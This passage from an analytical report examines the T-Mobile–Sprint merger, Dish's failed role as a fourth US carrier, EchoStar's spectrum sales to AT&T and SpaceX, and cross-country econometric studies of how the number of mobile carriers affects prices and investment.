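They worried more about the wholesale market. T-Mobile and Sprint supplied nearly 68 per cent of the connections that MVNOs resold, and the merger would raise the wholesale HHI by 2,256 points. A carrier that hosts an MVNO may lose customers to it. A small carrier has less to lose this way than a large one, so T-Mobile and Sprint had been more willing hosts than AT&T and Verizon.

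The companies' main defence was that one combined network could carry far more traffic than two separate ones. T-Mobile had low-band spectrum, which covered long distances. Sprint had a lot of mid-band spectrum at 2.5 GHz but couldn't afford to deploy it widely. T-Mobile planned to use Sprint's spectrum on its own masts. David Evans, an economist working for the companies, said the extra capacity would lower the marginal cost of each gigabyte and therefore the price.

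Economides and colleagues replied that he had offered no proof. His argument is strongest where a network is nearly full and the carrier must add equipment to serve more traffic. With spare capacity, another gigabyte already costs the carrier almost nothing. The economists believed that both carriers had more spectrum than they needed, although much of Sprint's couldn't carry traffic until someone installed radios for it. They also objected to treating better rural 5G as an offset to higher prices in cities, because the customers paying more wouldn't be the ones getting the better service.

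### What Dish received and what it promised

Dish had spent years buying spectrum but had hardly used any. The settlement was meant to turn it into a carrier in stages. Dish would start with Sprint's prepaid customers, serve them over T-Mobile's network, and move them to its own network as it built one.

| Part of the settlement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Customers | Sprint's prepaid business, with about 8.7 million customers |
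| Network access | The right to resell service on T-Mobile's network for seven years |
| Practical help | Billing, customer care and other services for up to three years |
| Spectrum | An option to buy Sprint's 800 MHz licences |
| Masts and shops | Access to those that T-Mobile no longer needed |
| Building deadline | 5G coverage for 70 per cent of the population by 14 June 2023 |
| Penalty for missing it | Up to $2.2 billion |

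Dish would begin with less than a fifth of Sprint's 54.3 million customers. These prepaid customers were the only asset Dish was certain to receive, and they could leave at the end of any month.

The network agreement made Dish depend on T-Mobile, its competitor. T-Mobile had to treat Dish's traffic and devices like its own, and officials would have to check that it did. Economides and colleagues pointed out that Makan Delrahim, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had criticised remedies of this kind in a 2017 speech. Delrahim called the Dish remedy structural, meaning that it would create a competitor and then need little supervision. The economists thought the sale of the prepaid business was a small part of the remedy and that the supervised relationship made up nearly all the rest.

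They also doubted that Dish would want to build. A national network would cost an estimated $10 billion, and failing to build one would cost at most $2.2 billion. On those figures, building made sense only if Dish expected a network to earn at least $7.8 billion more than reselling T-Mobile's service. If Dish reached half the population by the deadline, it would owe only $580 million and get two more years. It could also lose some spectrum licences, but it had faced that risk before the merger.

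Good resale terms could discourage a company from building its own network. Drillisch, the German remedy taker that became 1&1, lost 43 per cent of its market value after it announced an interest in buying spectrum, because investors preferred its profitable resale business. The economists would have given Dish less than seven years on T-Mobile's network, on terms that got worse over time. That would have given Dish more reason to build, but it would also have made an already risky venture harder to finance.

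T-Mobile's chief executive, John Legere, gave another reason for doubt when he told investors just after the settlement that the company's profit targets hadn't changed. He would presumably have lowered them if he had expected Dish to take many customers.

### The argument that no replacement was needed

The International Center for Law & Economics (2019), a research centre whose funders include telecoms companies, told the Justice Department that the Dish remedy was probably unnecessary. It reviewed 18 recent studies of mobile mergers and market concentration and found the evidence on prices inconclusive. Every study that found a statistically significant effect of four-to-three mergers on investment found an increase.

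The centre expected a benefit in the United States because AT&T and Verizon were much larger than T-Mobile and Sprint, and three carriers of similar size might compete harder than two strong ones and two weak ones. This is plausible, since a carrier with a poor network puts little pressure on the leaders. But similar firms may also find it easier to avoid a price war, and the Justice Department warned in its complaint of more coordination among the remaining three.

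The International Center for Law & Economics also cited a 2019 study that found mobile service was faster and more reliable in US markets where fewer firms held the spectrum. This finding is relevant to T-Mobile's plan for Sprint's 2.5 GHz licences, but it doesn't settle the question of prices. Comparing markets also can't easily separate the effect of concentrated spectrum from the effects of other local differences.

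### Why the states lost in court

A group of states had sued to block the merger in June 2019, before the federal settlement, and continued the suit after it. By the trial that December, the plaintiffs were 13 states and the District of Columbia. They estimated the harm at $4.5 billion a year or more, about $13 for each of the country's roughly 350 million mobile subscriptions.

Judge Victor Marrero ruled against the states in February 2020. He accepted that the merger would make the market concentrated enough to presume harm, but found the companies had rebutted the presumption. He believed the combined network would have much more capacity at a lower cost per customer, and that T-Mobile's managers would keep trying to take customers from AT&T and Verizon. He didn't expect Sprint to remain a serious national competitor on its own. He also expected Dish to build its network, since it had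 spectrum, customers and a contract with T-Mobile, and faced penalties if it failed.

The two sides' economists had produced models with opposite results, and Marrero gave little weight to either. He relied heavily on executives' testimony and remarked that antitrust cases virtually turn a judge into a "fortuneteller". His forecast was largely right about the merged network but wrong about Dish. Testimony about how managers intend to compete is also a weak guarantee because those managers may leave. Legere stepped down when the merger closed on 1 April 2020, and T-Mobile has since changed its chief executive again.

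### The network Dish built

Dish took over the prepaid business, whose main brand was Boost, in July 2020. Many Boost customers had phones that worked only on Sprint's old 3G network, and T-Mobile soon announced that it would close that network earlier than Dish had expected. Dish complained, and the Justice Department told both companies it was concerned. T-Mobile delayed the closure by three months, to March 2022. In the meantime, Dish had signed a ten-year contract, worth at least $5 billion, to use AT&T's network instead.

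Dish launched its own network in 2022, starting in Las Vegas, and covered 70 per cent of the population by the June 2023 deadline. The seven economists had been "highly skeptical" that it would ever build a network, and they were wrong about that. The penalties and the risk to its licences seem to have been enough to make Dish build what the settlement required.

Meeting Dish's target wouldn't replace Sprint, which reached more than 90 per cent of Americans. Because the target was based on population, Dish could also start with the cities. The economists estimated that a carrier could cover half of all Americans by building in the most urban 15 per cent of the country.

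Dish's more serious problem was finding customers for its network. It had about seven million mobile customers at the end of 2024, well below the 8.7 million in Sprint's prepaid business, even though it had since bought several small MVNOs. Most of its customers still used AT&T's or T-Mobile's network. A $10 billion network costs over $1,400 per customer if it serves seven million people, but less than $200 per customer if it serves the 54 million that Sprint had.

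Dish was also short of money. Its satellite-television business was losing subscribers every year, and interest rates had risen sharply since 2020. It merged with its sister company EchoStar at the end of 2023. A few months later it let its option on Sprint's 800 MHz licences lapse instead of paying about $3.6 billion for them.

### How the fourth network closed

In May 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, opened inquiries into whether EchoStar was meeting its licence obligations and using its spectrum well. SpaceX, which wanted some of those frequencies for its Starlink satellites, had complained that EchoStar barely used them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026), EchoStar said Carr told it to sell spectrum or face losing its licences. EchoStar found two buyers within four months.

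| Buyer | Spectrum | Price | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 50 MHz, in the 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz bands | $23 billion | Closed on 28 July 2026 |
| SpaceX | About 65 MHz, mostly around 2 GHz | $19.6 billion in two deals | Final transfer expected about 30 November 2027 |

EchoStar stopped building its network in August 2025 and had moved all of its traffic to AT&T by 15 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Eyes Boost Mobile Takeover*. It kept its core, the computer systems that manage connections, but now rents the radio network. Neenan (2025), in *America Loses Dish, a National Wireless Carrier, in 2025*, counted four national carriers at the start of that year and three at the end.

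The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. It required AT&T to use its 600 MHz spectrum to serve 40 per cent of the people in the licensed areas within three years, instead of the usual five. SpaceX doesn't have to build masts if its satellites provide good enough service to ordinary phones, but it can lose the licences if they don't. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) reports that EchoStar also had to set aside $2.4 billion for tower companies and other suppliers, in case they won their lawsuits against it.

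At least eight of those suppliers were suing Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that had built the network, for stopping payments on its leases. Dish Wireless argued that the FCC had forced its parent to sell the spectrum, and that this excused it from the contracts. In June it filed for bankruptcy, as did Dish's satellite-television business. EchoStar partly blamed the delay in receiving AT&T's money.

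The 2019 settlement still required Dish to run a mobile network. The Justice Department, which had negotiated that requirement, asked a federal court to end it. Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reported that the judge agreed. The order came on 17 July 2026, eight months after the network stopped carrying traffic and less than a year before the settlement was due to expire. AT&T completed its purchase eleven days later.

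### Remedy, entrant or regulator?

EchoStar's claim that the FCC forced it out has some basis, although EchoStar has an interest in making it, since it is also Dish Wireless's defence against its creditors. Boost had been growing again, from about 7.0 million customers at the end of 2024 to 7.5 million in September 2025, and in 2024 the FCC had given Dish more time to finish its network. Carr ended this leniency within a year. Without his intervention, EchoStar would probably have kept the network running for longer.

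Even without pressure from the FCC, Dish might not have kept its network running much longer. After five years it had about 2 per cent of US mobile customers, and its parent, EchoStar, had more than $20 billion of debt. Free started with no customers in France, a much smaller country, and signed up about 10 million in its first three years. The FCC's pressure helps explain why Dish closed its network in 2025, but not why the network had so few users by then.

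The terms of the remedy partly explain this. Dish spent its first two years dealing with the closure of Sprint's old network, and it had to pay for both access to rivals' networks and its own masts. But Iliad, which entered Italy as a remedy taker with spectrum, sites and roaming, also depended on a competitor at first and still built a successful network. Dish had never run a mobile business, and it chose a new kind of network that used software and equipment from many suppliers and took a long time to get working.

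As part of the remedy, the Justice Department chose Dish to become the new carrier. It needed a company with spectrum, and few others had any. T-Mobile also took part in the negotiations, and it had an incentive to prefer a weak competitor to a strong one. Economides and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the merging companies would never knowingly create a disruptive rival.

The value of the spectrum also made it easier for Dish to leave the market. EchoStar's spectrum sales were worth $42.6 billion, about nineteen times the largest penalty in the settlement. Dish had bought some of that spectrum after 2019, so the penalty couldn't have been based on the final price. But no fine of a few billion dollars could have kept a struggling carrier in business once it had an offer that large. A ban on selling to the three national carriers might have been more effective, but it could have left the spectrum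 idle if Dish failed anyway.

### Did customers pay more?

T-Mobile promised the FCC that it would offer the same or better price plans for three years after the merger. In 2024, a year after the promise ended, it raised prices on many older plans by $2 to $5 a month per line. AT&T and Verizon had raised some of their prices in 2022. But consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between early 2020 and early 2024, so a plan that stayed at the same price became about 18 per cent cheaper in real terms.

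The economists Thomas Hazlett and Robert Crandall found no sign that the merger had harmed customers. They looked at prices, data use and network quality before and after 2020, and at the share prices of AT&T and Verizon. If a merger makes it easier to raise prices, the other carriers benefit and their shares should rise. But AT&T's and Verizon's shares did poorly while T-Mobile's did very well, which suggests that T-Mobile had become a tougher competitor.

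Share prices are useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas the companies risk little by making their own forecasts. But other events also affected Verizon and AT&T. Verizon spent more than $45 billion in a single spectrum auction in 2021, and AT&T was unwinding its expensive purchase of the media company Time Warner. T-Mobile's shares would also have risen if it had kept most of the merger's savings as profit.

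A comparison of prices over time has a different weakness, because prices might have fallen further without the merger. Customers of AT&T and Verizon made this argument in a 2022 lawsuit against T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom. They said that quality-adjusted prices had been falling quickly before the merger and that the decline slowed after it. In 2023 a federal judge let the case continue, which meant only that the judge found the claim plausible.

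That argument has the opposite problem, because prices might have fallen more slowly even without the merger. Carriers were paying for 5G, and the years before 2020 included an unusually fierce price war over unlimited data plans. The merger covered the whole United States, so there is no unaffected American market for comparison.

Cable companies make the merger's effect even harder to isolate. Comcast and Charter sell mobile service as MVNOs, mainly over Verizon's network, and often at very low prices to keep their broadband customers. Together they had about 5 million mobile lines at the end of 2020 and nearly 18 million four years later. They have gained far more customers than Dish, so some of the price pressure that Hazlett and Crandall credit to the three carriers may have come from cable. Their growth is some evidence that a merger to three carriers needn't end price competition,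 at least while an MVNO has a good contract and another business to support it.

The evidence on network quality is clearer. T-Mobile quickly put Sprint's 2.5 GHz spectrum into use, covering about 300 million people with it by late 2023. Opensignal and another testing company, Ookla, regularly ranked its 5G network the fastest in the country, though both sell their data to carriers. T-Mobile also used spare capacity to sell home broadband, which had more than six million customers by the end of 2024.

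Sprint and T-Mobile had each announced national 5G plans before the merger, so some of this improvement would have happened without it. But Sprint had held its mid-band spectrum for years without finding the money to use it fully. The merger probably gave customers a better 5G network several years sooner. Its effect on prices is much less certain. Under competition law, gains to broadband customers usually don't excuse harm to mobile customers.

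### The Justice Department's warning in 2025

T-Mobile agreed in 2024 to buy most of UScellular, the largest regional carrier, for about $4.4 billion. The Justice Department closed its investigation in July 2025 without suing. Gail Slater, the head of its antitrust division, concluded that UScellular couldn't keep up with the cost of upgrading its network and that its customers would get better service from T-Mobile.

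Slater was still uneasy about the result. T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon already had more than 90 per cent of the country's mobile subscriptions, and once each had bought its share of UScellular's spectrum, they would also control more than 80 per cent of mobile spectrum. She warned that this concentration could prevent a new national carrier from entering or a smaller one from expanding.

Less than seven weeks later, AT&T agreed to buy 50 MHz of spectrum from EchoStar. Under its spectrum screen, the FCC would at most have examined the purchase more closely, and by then it was pressing EchoStar to sell. Regulators could defend each deal by arguing that the alternative was a failing carrier or idle spectrum. Together, the deals left the three large carriers with more of the spectrum that any fourth carrier would need.

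### SpaceX as the next fourth carrier

More than half of the spectrum that EchoStar agreed to sell is going to SpaceX, which wants to become a carrier. In August 2026, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, confirmed that the company would build a ground network to work with its satellites (Keverenge, 2026, *SpaceX reveals how Starlink Mobile plans to take on AT&T*). The service, Starlink Mobile, is supposed to open by the end of 2027. SpaceX has since ordered equipment for tens of thousands of sites from the chipmaker Qualcomm, according to *Starlink Mobile finally has an official rollout window* (Simons, 2026).

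SpaceX needs tower sites because satellites serve cities poorly. Each satellite beam covers a large area, and everyone in that area shares its capacity. SpaceX is negotiating leases on at least 80,000 tower sites and may also attach small transmitters to its broadband customers' Starlink dishes, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Eyes Boost Mobile to Break Into the US Wireless Market* (2026).

SpaceX also asked AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to let it use their networks as an MVNO while it builds its own. All three refused. The 2019 settlement gave Dish a right to use T-Mobile's network, but no such order protects SpaceX. The refusals fit the economists' prediction that fewer carriers would mean fewer willing hosts, though Sprint might also have refused a company openly planning to compete with it.

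The refusals led SpaceX back to EchoStar. By November 2026 the two companies had discussed a sale of Boost, which has network contracts with both AT&T and T-Mobile. SpaceX would probably need those carriers' consent to take over the contracts. Neither SpaceX nor EchoStar has confirmed a deal.

Executives at the established carriers say they aren't worried. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, called the plan for a ground network "not viable", and Tim Höttges of Deutsche Telekom, which controls T-Mobile, dismissed some of the claims for Starlink Mobile as far-fetched. One of the main criticisms was that Starlink Mobile wouldn't work well indoors. TelecomTV's *Spectrum deal advances Starlink’s ‘major mobile carrier’ plan* notes that AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon have nevertheless formed a joint venture to encourage other satellite services.

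In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy low-band spectrum that could help with this. The licences cover almost the whole population with up to 14 MHz at 800 MHz. The seller, the investment firm Grain Management, had bought them from T-Mobile earlier in the year, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX buys more mobile spectrum in 800MHz band*. Dish once had an option to buy these former Sprint licences for about $3.6 billion. Estimates put SpaceX's price at roughly $8 billion.

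The FCC accepted SpaceX's application for review on 10 November, according to iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vyšachovat mobilní operátory*. Acceptance means the application is complete enough to consider, not that the FCC has approved it. Baldock (2026) reports in *FCC accepts SpaceX application to acquire 800MHz spectrum* that SpaceX would inherit Grain's obligations. It could meet them with a ground network that reaches set shares of the population by 2029 and 2034, or with satellites that meet quality and speed standards by 2029, 2031 and 2036.

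AT&T asked the FCC to examine the purchase closely, four months after completing its own purchase from EchoStar. *AT&T to FCC* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ukrainian groups and an organisation called Frequency Forward wanted the FCC to block the purchase because SpaceX had restricted its service in Ukraine. The FCC was still taking submissions until 8 December and had not yet announced a decision.

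## What cross-country studies find about three carriers against four

T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint affected the whole United States at once, so economists had no unaffected American market to compare with it. Other countries can provide a comparison because several went from three carriers to four, or from four to three, in different years. Economists have pooled these changes to estimate how gaining or losing a carrier affects prices and investment. The independent studies mostly find that prices are higher with fewer carriers. Findings on investment are much less consistent.

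### How the comparisons work

Simply comparing prices in countries with three carriers and countries with four would be misleading. A mountainous country with high wages is expensive to cover, so it will tend to have high prices and few carriers, even if having few carriers does not raise prices.

A panel, which follows the same countries over many years, removes part of this problem. Researchers give each country its own baseline, called a fixed effect, to account for whatever stays the same there, such as its mountains. They give each quarter one too, to account for changes that affect every country, such as cheaper equipment. They then check whether prices in a country departed from the general trend when its number of carriers changed. This is the difference-in-differences method that economists used for single European mergers, applied to many countries together.

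Fixed effects can't remove causes that change over time, such as market conditions that partly determine the number of carriers and also affect prices. Suppose a price war pushes bills 15 per cent below their usual level, and the weakest carrier sells itself to a rival. Bills might have recovered without the merger, but the study would count the whole recovery as the merger's effect.

### Bills in 33 countries

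*Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2017) covers 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2002 to 2014, and its main results use data from 2006 onward. Valletti was the European Commission's chief competition economist when the paper appeared, and the three had written an earlier version for the Centre on Regulation in Europe.

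The price data came from Teligen, a firm that collects mobile tariffs. Teligen defines a fixed basket of calls and texts (and, from 2012, data) for a light, medium or heavy user. Each quarter it finds the cheapest way to buy that basket from each of a country's two largest carriers. Between 2006 and 2014, the average annual bill was €179 for a light user, €498 for a medium user and €1,018 for a heavy user. Data on customers and investment came from a Bank of America Merrill Lynch database.

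In words, their equation for prices is

log(bill) = baseline for this carrier, country and type of user + baseline for this quarter + *β* × concentration + effects of income, contract type and call-connection fees + unexplained remainder

The aim is to estimate *β*, the effect of concentration. They measured concentration first by the number of carriers and then by the HHI.

The cross-country studies rely on the argument that governments set the number of carriers more or less arbitrarily when they licensed 3G. International decisions fixed the amount of spectrum, which left room for four or five licences whether a country already had two carriers or five. Sweden announced five licences and then cut the number to four, while Britain went from four to five. Britain's fifth licence supports the argument because it depended on engineers finding room for it. Mergers are harder to treat as arbitrary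 because carriers choose when to merge.

Another problem with the HHI is that prices affect it. If the largest carrier cuts its prices and wins customers, the HHI rises while prices fall, which makes concentration look harmless. Genakos and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that changes the HHI but has no effect of its own on prices. They used the fees that carriers charge each other for connecting calls. Regulators cut these fees at different times and often let newcomers charge more than their larger rivals. The extra income helped newcomers grow, which lowered the HHI. The economists predicted each country's HHI from the gap between the highest and lowest fees and from the number of carriers, then related bills to the predicted HHI.

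This method is good but has two flaws. Large carriers have to pay the newcomer's higher fees, which may raise their own prices and make concentration look less harmful than it is. The prediction also uses the number of carriers, so the method doesn't correct for mergers that happen to follow a price war.

### From 16.3 per cent to 4–7 per cent

Genakos and colleagues found that one more carrier lowers bills by about 8.6 per cent. Using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, they estimated that a symmetric four-to-three merger raises bills by 16.3 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 24.7), or about €81 a year for a medium user. Bills were falling by 2.2 per cent a quarter over the study period, so such a merger would have cancelled a little under two years of declines.

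"Symmetric" here means four equal carriers become three equal carriers, which the economists treated as an HHI increase of 800 points. If the merging pair kept all their customers, the increase would be 1,250 points, and bills would rise by about 25 per cent under the same formula.

Real European mergers have mostly involved smaller carriers. For these, Genakos and colleagues predict price rises of 4 to 7 per cent, with 6.6 per cent for Hutchison's purchase of Orange in Austria and 3.7 per cent for T-Mobile's in the Netherlands. These figures are lower partly because the carriers are smaller and partly because they switched to an estimate of *β* based on European countries alone, which is about half as large. The table applies their different estimates of *β* to the same symmetric merger.

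| Countries and years | Basket | Rise in bills |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2006–2014 | Updated as usage changed | 16.3% |
| All, 2006–2014 | Fixed at 2006 usage | 13.0% |
| All, 2006–2014 | Fixed at 2002 usage | 10.3% |
| All, 2002–2014 | Updated | 11.2% |
| All, 2006–2009 | Updated | 6.6% |
| All, 2010–2014 | Updated | 38.5% |
| Europe, 2006–2014 | Updated | 8.2% |

Every version shows a price rise, which is good evidence that the effect is upward. But the size of the rise varies almost sixfold, and the estimate for 2010 to 2014 is very imprecise. The increases are smaller for the older baskets, which don't include mobile data, so concentration may have raised the price of data more than the price of calls.

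The average is also a poor guide to any one merger. Studies of individual mergers found price increases of 14 to 20 per cent in Austria and, according to Genakos and colleagues, 10 to 17 per cent in the Netherlands, well above what this model predicts. One reason may be that Teligen covers only the two largest carriers, which are seldom the ones merging, and rivals usually raise their prices by less than the merging firms do. Genakos and colleagues said that, because of the same gap in the data, their model wasn't suitable for judging Free's entry in France, where customers saved mostly by moving to Free or to the incumbents' new cheap brands.

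In separate estimates of entry and exit, a new carrier cut bills by about 9.3 per cent, while the loss of one raised them by only 4.3 per cent. Authorities often attach remedies to the mergers they clear and block some of the most harmful ones, so the mergers in the data probably harmed customers less than unreviewed mergers would have. If regulators stopped imposing conditions because of the 4.3 per cent figure, later mergers might raise bills by more.

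### More investment per carrier, but perhaps less in total

Carriers in more concentrated markets invested more. Genakos and colleagues estimate that the symmetric merger would raise each carrier's investment by 19.3 per cent, but there would be one fewer carrier. If four carriers each invest €100 million, the total is €400 million. Three carriers investing €119.3 million each would invest €358 million in total, 10.5 per cent less. To keep the total at €400 million, each of the three would have to invest a third more than before.

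Genakos and colleagues still call the effect on total investment inconclusive, because estimating it directly gave a different answer. The direct estimate implies a rise of 9.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of about 31 per cent. It rests on only 24 countries, and where a carrier's figures were missing, the economists assumed that it invested in proportion to its market share. The estimate for investment per carrier is also uncertain, with an interval from a rise of about 4 per cent to one of about 35 per cent. That range just includes the one-third increase that would leave total investment unchanged when four carriers become three.

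They also argue that mergers probably save money, because in theory total investment should fall without such savings, and they found no significant fall. This puts too much weight on a result that is also compatible with a fall of a tenth. Even if the savings are real, they may be savings in fixed costs, which carriers needn't pass on to customers.

Investment does not always measure what customers get. A merged carrier can spend less without making the service worse if it closes one of two masts on the same hill. The cost of joining two networks also counts as investment, even before anyone's connection improves. Genakos and colleagues say their study does not establish what the extra money buys or how much customers value it.

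Their figures suggest that carriers would keep most of the gain from a merger rather than invest it. At the averages in their data, the symmetric merger would raise each carrier's investment by about $32 million a quarter and its profit before interest, tax and depreciation by about $149 million.

A later study for the European Commission, by the consultancy Lear and others, covered 29 OECD countries from 2009 to 2019. BEREC's *Europe's Telecom Reality Check* (2026) reports that the study associated one more carrier with about 10 per cent more total investment in a country, though its other methods showed no reliable link. That result is closer to the findings of Genakos and colleagues when investment is measured per carrier. If total investment is 100 with three carriers and 110 with four, investment per carrier is 33.3 with three and 27.5 with four, so it is 21 per cent higher with three.

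### The carriers' own estimates

GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the carriers' trade association, published much larger figures in July 2026. Telecompaper's *GSMA urges European mobile market consolidation to bolster investment* reports that carriers in European countries with three networks invested about 48 per cent more over the past decade than those in countries with four. GSMA Intelligence's *Efficient operator scale in European mobile markets* (2026) also compared countries before and after mergers, and linked mergers to 28 to 38 per cent higher investment and about 25 per cent faster networks.

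The table shows what each estimate would mean for total investment if four carriers became three, assuming the industry's figures are averages per carrier.

| Source | Rise in investment per carrier | Change in total investment |
|---|---|---|
| Genakos and colleagues | 19.3% | −10.5% |
| Lear and others, for the Commission | 21% | −9% |
| GSMA Intelligence, mergers, low estimate | 28% | −4% |
| No change in the total | 33.3% | 0 |
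| GSMA Intelligence, mergers, high estimate | 38% | +3.5% |
| GSMA Intelligence, three-carrier against four-carrier countries | 48% | +11% |

On this reading, even the industry's analysis of mergers implies that total investment hardly changes. The 48 per cent figure implies a clear rise, but it comes from comparing countries that may differ in more than their number of carriers. The unit is also in doubt, because the Greek trade publication InfoCom described the figure as investment per connection. If so, total investment would be 48 per cent higher for the same number of customers.

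GSMA Intelligence concludes that investment and network performance are best when the HHI is between about 3,100 and 4,000, above the current European average. Three equal carriers have an HHI of 3,333, and four carriers with 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent of the market have an HHI of 3,250, so both markets fall in that range. Even if the range is right, a country with four carriers could reach it without losing one.

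The study also found that concentration hadn't raised prices in the 4G and 5G years. The GSMA's *Operators with greater scale deliver 48% more investment across Europe’s mobile markets* (2026) says customers would get better quality at the same price. The GSMA's members would profit from easier mergers, which is a reason for independent economists to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

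### What pooled spectrum does to speed

Price studies treat a plan with 10 gigabytes of data as the same product whether the network is fast or slow. A merger can make the network faster without new spectrum, because one large network handles uneven demand better than two small ones.

A simple queueing model shows why. In the model, a user's average speed is the network's capacity minus its average traffic. Suppose two carriers in a town each have a mast with a capacity of 100 megabits per second and average traffic of 60, so each carrier's customers get 40. If the two merge and put all their spectrum on one mast, its capacity is 200 and its traffic is 120, so everyone gets 80. Speeds double with the same spectrum and traffic and half as many masts, because customers can now use capacity that would have sat idle on the other carrier's mast while their own was busy.

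If four equal carriers became three under the same assumptions, speeds would rise by a third, from 40 to 53. The merged carrier could instead cut costs by building less, which would leave speeds at 40.

*Market Structure, Investment, and Technical Efficiencies in Mobile Telecommunications* (Elliott, Houngbonon and colleagues, 2025) includes gains of this kind in a model in which carriers choose both their prices and their infrastructure. It estimates the model with French data on customers and networks, then simulates markets with different numbers of carriers. A structural model can simulate a market that has never existed, which a panel study can't, but its results depend more on its assumptions.

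In the simulations, adding carriers lowers both prices and download speeds. In the working-paper version, Elliott and colleagues found that customers do best with a moderate number of carriers, and that the best number is higher for people with lower incomes, presumably because they care more about a cheap plan than a fast one. Any number a regulator chooses therefore favors some groups of customers over others.

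If Bourreau and colleagues are right that France's three incumbents held back cheap brands until Free arrived, the three competed less than they would have if each had acted independently. A simulation that assumes carriers don't coordinate would then make a three-carrier market look better than it was. Panel studies that measure only bills make it look worse, because they leave out the faster service.

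### Price per plan or price per gigabyte

Suppose a customer pays €20 a month for 10 gigabytes before a merger, and two years later pays €22 for 20. The bill has risen by 10 per cent, while the price per gigabyte has fallen by 45 per cent. A customer who needed the extra data is better off, but one who still uses 8 gigabytes and can't find a smaller plan pays €2 more a month for data they don't use.

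The studies use different measures. Genakos and colleagues priced fixed baskets, which is closer to what a customer who uses 8 gigabytes experiences. A 2023 paper by Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy, reviewed earlier work on mergers in Austria, Ireland, Germany and the United States. Compass Lexecon also analysed how fast revenue per gigabyte fell in those four countries, Italy and the Netherlands. Aimene and co-authors looked at voice and data separately and found that calls became more expensive and data cheaper after mergers. In Genakos and colleagues' baskets, by contrast, the harm seems to come mostly from data.

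Revenue per gigabyte falls almost everywhere, with or without a merger, because people use more data each year. In Britain, where the average user's data nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2023, revenue per gigabyte would have fallen by 74 per cent even if bills hadn't changed. A fall after a merger is evidence of the merger's effect only if it is faster than in similar countries without one, and even then people may have started watching more video for other reasons.

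Revenue per user, a third measure, has the opposite weakness because it rises when customers choose bigger plans, even if no plan has become more expensive. It also includes the fees other carriers pay for connecting incoming calls. Genakos and colleagues found no link between concentration and revenue per user in the same countries where bills rose with concentration, and concluded that revenue per user is a poor measure of prices.

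The study for the Commission by Lear and others found that one more carrier is associated with 7 per cent less revenue per user, which BEREC treats as a price cut. InfoCom's *Strand Consult* (2026) reports that the consultancy Strand Consult objected to this interpretation. The objection is sound, but it doesn't reverse the finding. Revenue per user could be lower because customers pay less for the same service or because they buy smaller plans, and the measure alone can't show which.

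### BEREC against the carriers

BEREC published its own report in draft in March 2026 and in final form on 6 October, while the Commission was still revising its merger guidelines. BEREC concluded that mergers between carriers were unlikely to increase investment, innovation or competition, according to Telecompaper's *Berec report finds EU telco consolidation unlikely to boost investment*. It also said that EU rules weren't holding back mergers within countries or across borders.

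BEREC's evidence on the effect of the number of carriers comes mostly from the study by Lear and others and from its own earlier work on Austria, Ireland and Germany. BEREC also cites Vodafone's exits from Italy, Spain and Hungary and Telefónica's ongoing sale of businesses across Latin America as evidence that large groups don't always want to be larger. These examples are reasonable evidence against the idea that carriers need to be in many countries, but they have little bearing on four-to-three mergers, where the expected savings come from running one network instead of two in the same place.

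BEREC also argues that European carriers can already afford to invest. The average return on capital of 14 large groups rose from 8.9 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent in 2024, compared with a cost of capital of about 6.1 per cent. But the 6.1 per cent is what national regulators allow for older fixed-line networks, which are probably a safer investment than 5G. And an average across large international groups doesn't show that the smallest carrier in a country earns enough to build another network.

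The two sides measure investment differently. According to InfoCom, the carriers' association Connect Europe put telecoms investment in 2024 at €118 per person in Europe and €217 in the United States. BEREC replied with figures for 2023 that put investment at 19.6 per cent of revenue in Europe and 18.3 per cent in the United States and Canada together. Both sets of figures can be right, because Americans spend roughly twice as much on telecoms. Strand Consult pointed out that a high ratio of investment to revenue may just mean that revenue is low. Whether €118 is too little depends on what a network costs to build in Europe, which neither ratio measures.

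Strand Consult also faulted BEREC for citing a forecast of $1.5 trillion in worldwide mobile investment over the eight years from 2023 to 2030. In the same forecast, annual spending falls from $201 billion to $171 billion. Mistakes like this weaken BEREC's account of the industry's finances, but they don't affect the estimates of an extra carrier's effects.

### Using an average to choose a number

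Lear and others estimated that Europeans would save about €800 million a year if every EU country had four carriers. That is less than €2 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people, although the whole saving would go to customers in countries that now have fewer than four. The estimate again depends on treating lower revenue per user as lower prices. It also leaves out the cost of the additional networks, and much of the saving would come out of carriers' current profits.

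Regulators can learn something from these studies about the difference between three carriers and four, but hardly anything about whether a fifth would help, because very little of the evidence comes from markets with more than four. In Genakos and colleagues' price data, 58 per cent of the observations come from markets with two or three carriers, 34 per cent from markets with four, and only 8 per cent from markets with five or more. They estimated that bills were about 16 per cent lower with four carriers than with two or three. For five or more, the estimated reduction was 8 per cent, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

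The studies also cover different lengths of time. Genakos and colleagues looked for price changes in the same quarter as a change in concentration. Because networks take years to build, they tried adding a delay to their investment estimates, but couldn't work out how long the effect takes. Carriers can therefore still argue that the benefits arrive late. Connect Europe's *New study outlines a dynamic, long-term approach to EU merger assessments* (2026) describes a framework for counting such benefits, which the consultancy BRG prepared for the GSMA. Officials could use it to decide what to look for, but they would still need to follow merged carriers for eight or ten years to see whether the benefits came.

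The studies also differ in which events they count as the loss of a carrier. Compass Lexecon's analysis of revenue per gigabyte includes Italy among its six countries, although a merger remedy there brought in Iliad and kept the number of carriers at four. Panel datasets usually leave out MVNOs, so they don't distinguish a country with three carriers and several strong MVNOs from one with three carriers and no MVNOs.

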